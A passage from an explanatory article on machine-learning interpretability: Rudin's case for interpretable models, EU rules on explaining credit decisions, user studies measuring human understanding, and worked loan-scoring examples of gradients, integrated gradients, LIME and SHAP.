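So the small network is easier to simulate than the big linear model, and easier to grasp as a whole than the tree. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that anyone who calls a model interpretable should say in what sense. He also points out that a linear model often needs heavily engineered features to match a deep network's accuracy. The lender may then be able to read the weights easily but struggle to understand the features they apply to.

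### Rudin's argument for interpretable models

Rudin argues against explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions, such as whether a court releases a defendant or a doctor operates. Leblanc (2023), in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, quotes the central step of her argument: if an explanation were completely faithful to what a model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. So an explanation that differs from the model must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with a black box on 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant can't know which group he is in.

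The claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because a one-line description can match a network's outputs exactly and still be much simpler than the network, as with the network that learned to compute absolute values. Rudin could reply that once somebody has found and verified such a description, people should use it instead of the network. That seems right for high-stakes decisions, and it leaves her practical advice intact. Explanations of useful black boxes are also rarely both exact and this simple.

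People accept black boxes mainly because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, at least when the data consist of meaningful features. Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On data from Broward County, Florida, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of prior offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS. A defendant can read these rules and dispute an error in his data, such as a wrong count of his prior offences, though the rules may still be unfair.

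Rudin also has a more general argument for expecting simple models to exist. For most data sets, many different models are almost equally accurate. If F is the collection of models under consideration, this set consists of every model f in F for which

error(f) ≤ lowest error in F + ε

where ε is a small loss of accuracy that the user would accept. Researchers call it the Rashomon set, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that people can understand. This is a reason to look for a simple model before using a complicated one, and the search can fail.

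For example, if all the past borrowers lived in areas with index 1, models A and B would make the same decisions about all of them and have the same error. The lender could then choose A, which has one term fewer, without losing accuracy on its records. But the choice matters, because A and B treat applicants from other areas differently and the lender cannot tell from its records which is better. With two readable formulas, a manager can at least see what she is choosing between, whereas with two black boxes she might not know that they differed.

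Lenders could plausibly follow Rudin's advice. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, used logistic regression and gave interpretability as a reason. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum, much like model A's, and converts it into a probability.

Leblanc accepts many of Rudin's criticisms but argues that interpretable models need explanations too. One of his examples is Anscombe's quartet, four small data sets that look very different on a graph but produce nearly the same fitted line. Someone who understands the line perfectly still can't tell from it whether it suits the data. A readable formula doesn't establish fairness either. Model A doesn't use area, but if incomes are lower in some areas, it will refuse more people there. A regulator would need data on applicants to find that out. Leblanc also notes that simplicity constraints can make training harder,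 because the algorithm may have to choose which features to keep instead of just adjusting every weight a little at a time.

He therefore recommends using explanation tools on interpretable models. A tool might show how often each feature changes a decision, which a person can't learn from the formula alone because it also depends on the applicants. She can also check the tool's output against the model, since she can read it.

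### When nobody knows an interpretable alternative

Rudin's advice is hardest to apply to large language models, which power chatbots. Moshkovitz and colleagues, including Rudin, say that interpretable models are preferable when feasible, but that language models and many other modern models have no known interpretable design. For such models, post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

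The argument from many equally accurate models gives little help with language models. There may well be an enormous number of language models with similar performance, but the known ones are all very large networks. A loan model can work from a few columns with agreed meanings, whereas a chatbot has to handle almost anything a person might write. No one knows how to get comparable ability from a list of rules or a weighted sum that a person could read. Such a design may be possible, but a hospital or bank can't buy one today.

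For these tasks, the options are an opaque model, a less capable one, or no model. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power too quickly, because an institution's demand for transparency may partly reflect a bias against new methods. A doctor might trust a simpler diagnostic model more but make worse decisions with it.

Rudin's argument still applies to parts of many systems. If a lender already has an applicant's income and debt as numbers, it does not need a language model to produce a score. If it has only bank statements, it might reasonably use a language model to extract those numbers and then apply model A. The applicant could follow the scoring and check the extracted figures, even though neither he nor the lender could follow the extraction.

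### What European law requires

Courts have to decide whether a particular person received enough of an explanation, however researchers define the word. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) faced this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Case C-203/22), which it decided on 27 February 2025. According to the judgment, a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score, said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed a trade secret protected the rest. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at the score.

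Her claim rested on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase "an explanation of the decision" appears only in the GDPR's preamble, so researchers had long disputed whether the law gave people a right to an explanation.

A Vienna court, which had to enforce the 2019 ruling, asked an expert what the firm should disclose. His list included the personal data it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. He also wanted the firm to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after the customer's, so she could check whether the information was accurate.

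The CJEU held that there is a right to an explanation that enables the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The company must describe the "procedure and principles" so that people can understand which of their personal data it used, MLex reports in *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). A company that thinks this would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or court, which will balance the interests.

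Lawyers have summarised the ruling in conflicting ways. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) says that companies must provide detailed information on "the data and formulas". Data Protection Hub's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria* describes an explanation "instead of disclosure of the algorithm". The second summary is closer to the judgment. The Court said that neither a complex formula by itself nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be sufficient to tell people how far the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. One example would be telling the refused applicant what income he needed.

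A formula as simple as model A would be enough only if the applicant can follow algebra, and no applicant could use a deep network's weights to challenge a refusal. In this respect the Court's test resembles the definitions that treat explainability as a person's understanding. But it also requires the procedure and principles that the company actually applied, so a justification that played no part in the decision would fail, even though it could support an explanation in ISO's sense. Similarly, Broniatowski quotes an American credit rule that requires lenders to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored".

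The EU's AI Act adds two duties for "high-risk" systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires providers to make a system transparent enough for its deployer, the organisation that uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy and known risks. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, so the GDPR may instead cover many fully automated credit refusals.

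Under the 2024 text of the Act, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13, until as late as 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The proposed delay did not cover the chapter that contains Article 86.

A formula alone would satisfy neither article. A bank that buys model A can easily interpret a score, but it cannot learn from the formula that the provider trained the model only on borrowers from areas with index 1, or how often the model is wrong elsewhere. The formula also leaves out the role the score played in the decision, which Article 86 requires the bank to explain. If a clerk can overrule the model, an applicant needs to know whether the clerk considered doing so. A bank could meet both duties without publishing a formula if it could give accurate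 and useful information in some other form. This is difficult with a deep network, because the bank must first identify the main elements of the decision.

The Act's vocabulary does not closely match any of the usages in the table. Article 13 refers to interpreting an output, which is close to NIST's definition of interpretability. Article 86 provides for "explanations" for ordinary people, but Broniatowski thinks interpretations usually serve them better.

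### Papers that do not define their objective

Moshkovitz and colleagues found that few researchers formally define what they are trying to achieve, even though several meanings are in circulation. In their survey of 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, about 77% mainly proposed a new method, but only 11% claimed to contain a formal mathematical definition of interpretability or explainability. About 20% claimed to be primarily theoretical, but on closer inspection their theory typically addressed side issues.

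Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model that classified the papers, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed, not whether the claims were true. The researchers describe the papers as coming from 2023 and 2024, though their detailed results also include ICLR 2025. The share of papers with a formal definition ranged from 7% to 16% across conferences.

The 11% figure is uncertain because the language model disagreed with the researchers on 12% of the answers they checked. If the error rate on this question was the same, the true share could be anywhere from zero, if every "yes" was wrong, to about 23%, if all the errors were wrong "no" answers. Formal definitions would be uncommon even at 23%. The researchers found an even smaller share at two other conferences, with none among 79 computer-vision papers and about 4% among 108 language-processing papers.

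The survey's question also does not match the recommendation. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical, as long as it specifies what is being explained and to whom. A paper that did this in plain words would meet their standard but still be counted in the survey as lacking a definition. Their example of good practice is the counterfactual explanation, which has the precise objective of finding the smallest change to the input that would alter the output.

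Their second survey suggests the vagueness causes problems in practice. Of 43 respondents, they excluded nine who had used only interpretable models, leaving 34 who had used post hoc tools. Twenty-four of these had used feature attribution, and together they named 16 techniques. Eighteen had chosen a method partly because it was easy to implement or well documented, and ten because it had rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not evaluated correctness at all, and five of those eight assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

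Most of the 34 respondents were still satisfied. Fifteen said the tools had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. Seven of the nine who used only interpretable models reported significant help. This may support Rudin's case for such models, but nine people are very few, and they may have had easier problems. The respondents were also mostly academics, with only six from industry, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

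Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put clear goals and tests ahead of new methods. One of the three objections they consider is that the field is too immature, since many current methods are so flawed that building theory on them would be a waste. They reply that they want goals and standards for judging future methods, and that these do not depend on the current ones. Another objection is that quick, informal methods help practitioners now. They agree that such methods can help but think shared principles would save more effort in the long run.

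The third objection is that agreement could emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where successful methods came before the theory. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the number of images a network classified correctly, and that explainability has no equivalent. This is their strongest point, but it is a more direct argument for measurement than for formal definitions, because researchers improved image classifiers for years without a formal definition of seeing. A comparable measure for explanations would have to show whether people do some task better with them, and only about 11% of the 617 papers claimed to include a study with human users.

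## Experiments that measure whether people understand a model

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They proposed replacing this with three levels of testing, which differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

### Three levels of evaluation

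Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with experts doing real tasks. A lender might give its loan officers real applications with the model's explanations and count how many of the model's mistakes the officers catch. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend also checking how well the experts do with explanations written by other people. This kind of evaluation is the most direct test of whether an explanation serves its purpose, but experts' time is expensive, and a good result with loan officers is weak evidence about how doctors would do.

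Human-grounded evaluation uses laypeople and simplified tasks. For example, members of the public might predict whether the lender's model would approve invented applicants. Researchers can recruit many more people this way and control how hard the task is. But someone who predicts the model's decisions well in a short exercise might still miss its mistakes when using it at work.

Functionally grounded evaluation does not involve people. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for understanding, such as the number of features. By that measure, model A is more interpretable than model B because it leaves out area. Doshi-Velez and Kim think these tests are most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the property matters. Many researchers skip those experiments. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 56% of papers claimed to test faithfulness, which is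 how well an explanation matches what the model does, and far fewer claimed to include a user study.

### What the participants have to do

The two leading definitions of explainability suggest different tasks. In forward simulation, a person predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the person predicts how a change to the input would affect the output, or finds a change that would alter it. Participants in *Rules or Weights?* (2026) tried to find such a change by editing one attribute of a case, and succeeded if the AI's prediction changed.

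Counterfactual simulation can be the harder task. Suppose the lender uses model B (score = 2 × income − debt − area − 3) and refuses an applicant with income 2, debt 2 and area 1, whose score is −2. Someone who knows only that low income lowers the score can predict the refusal. But she may wrongly predict that an income of 3 would lead to approval. The score would then be 0, and the lender approves only scores above 0.

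Other experiments test whether people notice when the model is wrong, and whether they rely on it only when it is right. These tasks require knowledge of the world as well as of the model. An officer who knows that an applicant starts a much better job next month can see that the model's refusal may be a mistake, but she can't learn about the job from the model's formula.

Researchers also ask people to rate explanations or pick the better of two. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviews 100 articles on user studies and describes rating scales as commonly used alongside objective measures such as accuracy and completion time. Ratings are easy to collect, but they measure only whether people feel that they understand.

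### A simulatability score, and how to inflate it

The usual score for simulatability is a difference:

simulatability score = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

Suppose the lender uses model B, and a clerk who has never seen the formula studies 16 past decisions. She then predicts the decisions on 20 new applicants, half of whom the model approves, and gets 12 right. Next she studies the same 16 past decisions again, this time with an explanation for each, such as "income added 6, debt subtracted 1, area subtracted 3, the constant subtracted 3". She predicts the same 20 decisions again and gets 17 right. Her accuracy rose from 60% to 85%, so the score is 25 percentage points. Without the first round, a researcher might have credited the explanations with all 85%, although the clerk would have got about 50% by tossing a coin.

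Suppose the explanations also appear next to the 20 test applicants. For one applicant, the clerk adds up 6 − 1 − 3 − 3, gets −1 and predicts a refusal. She gets all 20 right by addition alone, and the score rises to 40 points. Marking each approval with a green dot and each refusal with a red dot would produce the same score. Without the dots, she would be back at 60%, because she would have learned nothing about the model from them.

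Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, point out that many explanations reveal the model's output, and that three earlier studies had used the same examples for explanation and for prediction. In their own forward tests, they explained some cases and tested people on others. They also showed equal numbers of cases in which the model was right and wrong, because a participant who knows the subject could otherwise predict an accurate model's output by giving the true answer, without knowing how the model works.

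Their participants all took the test first without explanations and then with them. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, objected that people may improve through practice alone. Some of the clerk's 25 points could have come from seeing the 16 decisions twice. Colin and colleagues therefore tested each participant in only one condition, which removes the practice effect but requires more people. Some researchers use an AI model instead of human participants, though *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models can bypass the explanations.

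### How accurate an explanation has to be

Researchers usually assume that a more faithful explanation gives people a better understanding. Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) with 200 people who had at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant saw wavy curves and predicted whether an AI would put each one in class A or class B. The class depended on one short section of the curve, which had an added peak for class A or an added valley for class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size in the rest of the curve made this section hard to find by eye.

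A heat map showed which section supposedly mattered. For one group it covered the right section exactly, and for the other three the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it overlapped with that section. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted 20 more without feedback. The heat map stayed visible during the test, but it didn't reveal the answer because it didn't indicate whether the curve had a peak or a valley in the marked section.

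| Overlap with the right section | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) | Participants who could name the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Large errors in an explanation harm understanding. The effect of small errors is unclear, because the change in average score when overlap falls from 100% to 85% could plausibly be anywhere between a loss of about 15 points and a gain of about 2. With perfect heat maps, some people did very well while others scored close to chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody scored above 75%.

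Most people who saw perfect heat maps could not state the model's rule afterwards. Some participants predicted its outputs well but described the wrong pattern, so their accurate predictions did not show that they understood the model.

The experiment was artificial. Baer and colleagues simulated the AI's decisions, which is how they knew the true explanation, and the typical participant finished in about 12 minutes. Because every group saw heat maps, the results don't give a simulatability score, but they do show how much worse people do with bad explanations than with good ones.

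This finding revises an earlier one by Colin and colleagues, who compared six kinds of heat map for image classifiers in experiments with 1,150 people. They found that standard faithfulness scores did not predict which heat maps helped, and some of the least useful methods had among the best scores. But the methods also differed in the look and complexity of their heat maps, and Baer and colleagues note that such comparisons often involved only small differences in faithfulness. Both results can be true, because a small improvement in faithfulness may not help people even though a badly wrong explanation hurts them.

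### When it helps to know where a model looks

In experiments by Colin and colleagues, heat maps helped people predict a model's outputs on some tasks but not others. Participants studied five images with the model's outputs, took a short test without explanations, and repeated this twice with new images. In the first task, the model used the background, such as snow or grass, to distinguish huskies from wolves. On the third test, people who had trained with Grad-CAM heat maps correctly predicted 84% of the model's outputs, compared with 63% for people who had trained without explanations.

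In the second task, a model sorted leaves into two plant families that people cannot tell apart by shape. Three of the six methods, not including Grad-CAM, helped significantly, but less than the best methods had in the husky task. In the third task, the model often confused red foxes with kit foxes, and no method helped.

Colin and colleagues suspect that heat maps fail on the foxes because they show which part of an image matters to the model, but not what about that part matters. A person who sees snow highlighted can guess the rule, but one who sees a fox's ear highlighted still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's length, shape or colour. They found that heat maps helped less when the highlighted regions looked similar in the two classes, though this correlation across three sets of images is suggestive at best. The curves experiment also fits this explanation, since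 many people who knew exactly where to look still failed to work out what mattered there.

They also included a control group whose heat maps marked eye-catching parts of the image and had nothing to do with the model. They concluded that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but the evidence is thin. The control groups scored 0.95, 1.02 and 0.94, on a scale where people without explanations score 1 by definition.

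### Comparing different kinds of explanation

Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two tasks. One model judged whether a film review was positive, and the other predicted from a table of personal details whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The 32 participants, all undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, made 2,166 predictions in total.

Only two results were clearly positive. LIME, which approximates a model around one input with a simple weighted sum, raised accuracy on the income table by about 11 points, from a baseline of 71%. A method that showed people a similar example from the model's memory raised accuracy in counterfactual simulation by about 10 points. Both margins of error were around 9 points. Hase and Bansal reported 20 such comparisons, and at their significance threshold about one would look positive by luck even if no explanation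 helped. The two successes are therefore weaker evidence than they appear. Because the margins of error are wide, some of the methods that appeared to fail may have helped a little.

One example from the study shows how an accurate explanation can fail to help. The model classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and an explanation method called Anchor identified the presence of that word as a sufficient condition for the classification. Participants then had to predict the model's classification of an edited review, in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and other words also changed. The rule no longer applied, so it didn't help them predict the result. The model classified the edited review as negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of the 13 predictions people made after seeing an explanation were correct.

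Participants also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". They gave some of the highest ratings to a combination of four methods that did not clearly improve accuracy. Hase and Bansal also did not find that people predicted better when they rated an explanation more highly, although their data could not rule out a modest link. Baer and colleagues have since found that ratings correlated with accuracy only among people given fully correct explanations, so ratings are least informative when an explanation is faulty and a user most needs a warning.

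### Readable models and missed mistakes

The largest early experiments tested readable models rather than explanations of black boxes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues asked 3,800 people across four experiments to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Everyone saw the same apartments, the same eight facts about each one, and the same predictions for typical apartments. The model used either two or all eight of these facts, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

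As the researchers expected, people were best at predicting the model when it had two features and visible weights. But they were worst when it had eight features and visible weights, so they would have done better without seeing the formula. This supports using small readable models, as Rudin recommends, but a formula can stop helping long before it has thousands of terms, since eight were too many for people working quickly through a series of apartments.

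The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it priced an imaginary apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights stayed closer to its price than people who could not, even though the weights should have helped them spot the error. The result was the same in a second experiment, which used prices closer to those in the rest of the United States.

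The likely reason is that the formula distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and those who then saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts had in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants read a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. People who saw the weights could therefore still find mistakes, but they needed something to direct their attention. A regulator with a week to study the formula has more time than someone pricing a dozen apartments online, and might well notice the unusual number of bathrooms.

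### Relying on the model only when it is right

An explanation can also persuade people to follow a model more or less often. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured this in their third experiment with a quantity called weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave about the same weight to the small readable model as to the large hidden one. In the first experiment, participants reported slightly more confidence in the small readable model but did not follow it any more closely. On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had always accepted the model's price.

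Relying more on a model helps only when the model is right, and a rise in overall accuracy can hide the fact that people are also accepting more of its mistakes. Suppose a lender's model is right about 80 of 100 applicants. Without explanations, an officer follows it on 60 of those 80 and overrules it on 12 of its 20 mistakes, which gives 72 correct decisions. With explanations, she follows it on 72 of the 80 and overrules only 4 of the mistakes, which gives 76. Her accuracy has improved, but she catches a third as many of the model's errors, so the explanations have made her worse at her job if the lender kept her in the process to catch them.

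*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* describes a study of more than 1,500 people in which explanations made participants more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, even incorrect ones. But Baer and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations reduced excessive reliance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier research that the effects of explanations vary and can run counter to people's objective performance. A lender therefore can't assume that a result from one task will hold for its own officers.

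Technical training may not prevent people from misreading explanation tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools, one that builds readable models and another, SHAP, that assigns each feature a share of an output. They interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, watched 11 others try to uncover such problems with the tools, and then surveyed 197 people. The data scientists tended to trust the tools too much. Moshkovitz and colleagues cite the study as evidence that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand and misuse. Watching 11 people cannot establish how common this is, but it shows that a tool's intended users can misread it.

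### Chess concepts taught without words

Most of these experiments gave people an explanation and then measured what they had learned. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) instead taught chess grandmasters by example, without explanations. AlphaZero is a chess program that surpassed people without learning from human games, and the study looked for ideas that it uses and people do not.

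The researchers treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a weighted combination of its units. To find one, they compared the sequence of moves AlphaZero preferred with sequences it had considered and rejected, and searched for a direction that was consistently more or less active in the preferred sequence. They then tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero using example positions, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They also removed 27% of the rest because patterns in human games could account for them too well.

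Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles in three phases. First, each looked for the best move in positions that illustrated three or four concepts. Next, they saw AlphaZero's moves for the same positions, without a name or description of any concept. Finally, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the test was close to forward simulation.

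All four improved. Together they matched AlphaZero on 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Three of them had 12 puzzles each time and went from 0 to 5 correct, from 4 to 7 and from 3 to 5. The fourth went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. As a group, they did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two.

A study of four players shows at most that such teaching is possible, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, a measure of the uncertainty in that average. That standard error looks too small, because eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles imply at least 0.3 by the usual formula. The average would still be distinguishable from zero, but by a much smaller margin, and results from the same player are not independent.

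A bigger weakness is the lack of a comparison group. Seeing AlphaZero's moves may have prompted the grandmasters to look for counterintuitive ideas in general, without teaching them any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think that players of this strength look for such ideas anyway. They ran this comparison on the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned more from examples of a concept than from random positions from AlphaZero's games. An equivalent test for people would give the random positions to a second group of grandmasters. The score also doesn't separate understanding AlphaZero from understanding chess, because AlphaZero's move is usually very good and a player could find it for other reasons.

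Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that understanding must come from a verbal explanation. The grandmasters' comments suggest that they grasped some of the reasoning as well as the moves. One said a queen move was useful because it stopped an enemy knight and prepared a pawn advance that he called "not natural". It is difficult to judge how complete that understanding was, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article summarised in Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026). The article also notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would probably be unsatisfied with methods they could not fully explain to their peers.

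## How explanation tools produce an explanation

The tools in this section explain a model after training, without changing it. Most alter something, such as an applicant's income, and record what happens to the output. They differ in what they alter, by how much and from what starting point, so two tools can give different but correct explanations of the same refusal. The main example is again the refused applicant with income 2, debt 2 and area index 1, who scores −2 under model A (score = 2 × income − debt − 4).

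### Gradients

A gradient is a list with one number per feature. Each number is the rate at which the output changes when that feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. Model A's gradient is 2 for income, −1 for debt and 0 for area. These are the model's weights, so they are the same for every applicant.

The procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training can also calculate how the output would change with each feature. One backward pass through the network does this for all the features.

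In a network, the gradient depends on the applicant. The small network from earlier has score = 2u − v − 1, where u is income − debt and v is debt − 2, each replaced by 0 if negative. Someone with income 1 and debt 3 scores −2. A slight rise in income leaves u at 0, so the gradient for income is 0. But an income of 5 would raise u to 2 and the score to 2, and the lender would approve the loan. The gradient correctly describes the effect of a small change in income but is misleading as a guide to a large one.

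*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) requires that if two inputs differ in only one feature and get different outputs, an explanation of the difference gives that feature a non-zero number. Gradients can fail this test wherever the function is flat at the input, which the paper treats as a basic fault.

### Integrated gradients

Their alternative, integrated gradients, measures the gradient at many points instead of one. The user first chooses a baseline, an input to compare with, such as the average applicant. The method then works as follows:

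1. Move in a straight line from the baseline to the input, in small equal steps.
2. Calculate the gradient at each step.
3. Average the gradients for each feature.
4. Multiply each average by the difference between the feature's value in the input and in the baseline.

As a formula, with input x, baseline b and model f, the number for feature i is

(xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

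The earlier applicant has income 1 and debt 3, and the baseline is the average applicant, with income 3 and debt 1. In the first half of the path from the baseline to this applicant, income is higher than debt, and the gradient is 2 for income and −2 for debt. In the second half, it is 0 for income and −1 for debt. The average gradient over the whole path is therefore 1 for income and −1.5 for debt. Income falls by 2 along the path and debt rises by 2, so income gets 1 × −2 = −2 and debt gets −1.5 × 2 = −3. These add up to −5, the difference between this applicant's score of −2 and the average applicant's score of 3.

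If the steps are small enough, the scores from integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. Users can therefore check the calculation by adding up the scores. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the difference, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. The check only confirms the arithmetic, so scores calculated from a badly chosen baseline will also pass.

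Other routes also produce numbers with the right total. Changing income first and debt second would give −4 and −1. Sundararajan and colleagues argued for the straight line because it is the only single route that always treats interchangeable features equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers later found counterexamples to some of the original claims that the method is unique. The paper offers four new sets of conditions that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

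### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which imitates a model near one input with a short weighted sum. Its steps are:

1. Describe the input as parts that can be present or absent, such as the words in a message.
2. Make many altered copies by removing parts at random.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
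5. Find the weighted sum of a few parts that best matches the model's outputs, counting errors on heavily weighted copies most.

If f is the model and g is the simple imitation, the last step makes this total as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the copies z. The weight π(z) is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the copy's distance from the original and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The user also sets the maximum number of parts. The result is a list of parts with a number for each, showing which parts push the output up or down around this input.

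Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to explain a program that sorted newsgroup messages into atheism and Christianity with 94% accuracy. LIME's explanation of one classification gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The high accuracy had hidden this reliance on irrelevant words. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

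The width of the neighbourhood can change the answer. Suppose a simplified version of LIME explains the small network's score for the applicant with income 1 and debt 3 by varying only his income and weighting every copy equally. At incomes of 0, 1 and 2 the score is always −2, so the best line is flat and income appears not to matter. At incomes of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 the scores are −2, −2, −2, −2, 0 and 2, and the best line rises by about 0.74 per unit of income. The score actually rises by 0 per unit when income is below 3 and by 2 when it is above, so 0.74 is a fair summary of the wider range but isn't the true rate for anyone in it. The width wouldn't matter with model A, because model A is itself a weighted sum and LIME's line can match it exactly everywhere.

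The choice of parts also limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". If the parts are patches of the image, removing patches can't reveal the rule, because every patch has the tint.

### SHAP

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. In SHAP, the players are the model's input features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for one input and its average output.

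The user supplies the model, the applicant and a reference group, such as all past applicants. SHAP starts with nothing known about the applicant and adds his features one at a time. It records how much each addition changes the model's average output, then averages the changes over every possible order. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where M is the number of features and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have values from the reference group. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

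For the refused applicant under model A, with average income 3 and average debt 1, the values of v are:

- none of his features: 6 − 1 − 4 = 1
- his income only: 4 − 1 − 4 = −1
- his debt only: 6 − 2 − 4 = 0
- his income and debt: 4 − 2 − 4 = −2

Adding his area changes none of these scores. To find the value for income, the formula compares the score before and after adding his income in four situations: with nothing else, with debt, with area, and with both. These comparisons have weights of 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The score falls by 2 each time, so income gets −2. By the same method, debt gets −1 and area gets 0. The total is −3, which equals his score of −2 minus the average of 1.

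For a weighted sum whose features are treated as independent, a shortcut gives each feature's contribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For income this is 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. Lundberg and Lee give the starting point as the model's constant, which would be −4 here, but the contributions only add up correctly from the average score of 1.

The averaging matters when features interact. In the small network, the applicant with income 1 and debt 3 scores 5 lower than the average applicant. If we first change the average applicant's income to 1, the score falls by 4, and changing debt to 3 then lowers it by 1. If we change debt first, the score falls by 5, and changing income has no further effect. Averaging over the two orders gives −2 for income and −3 for debt.

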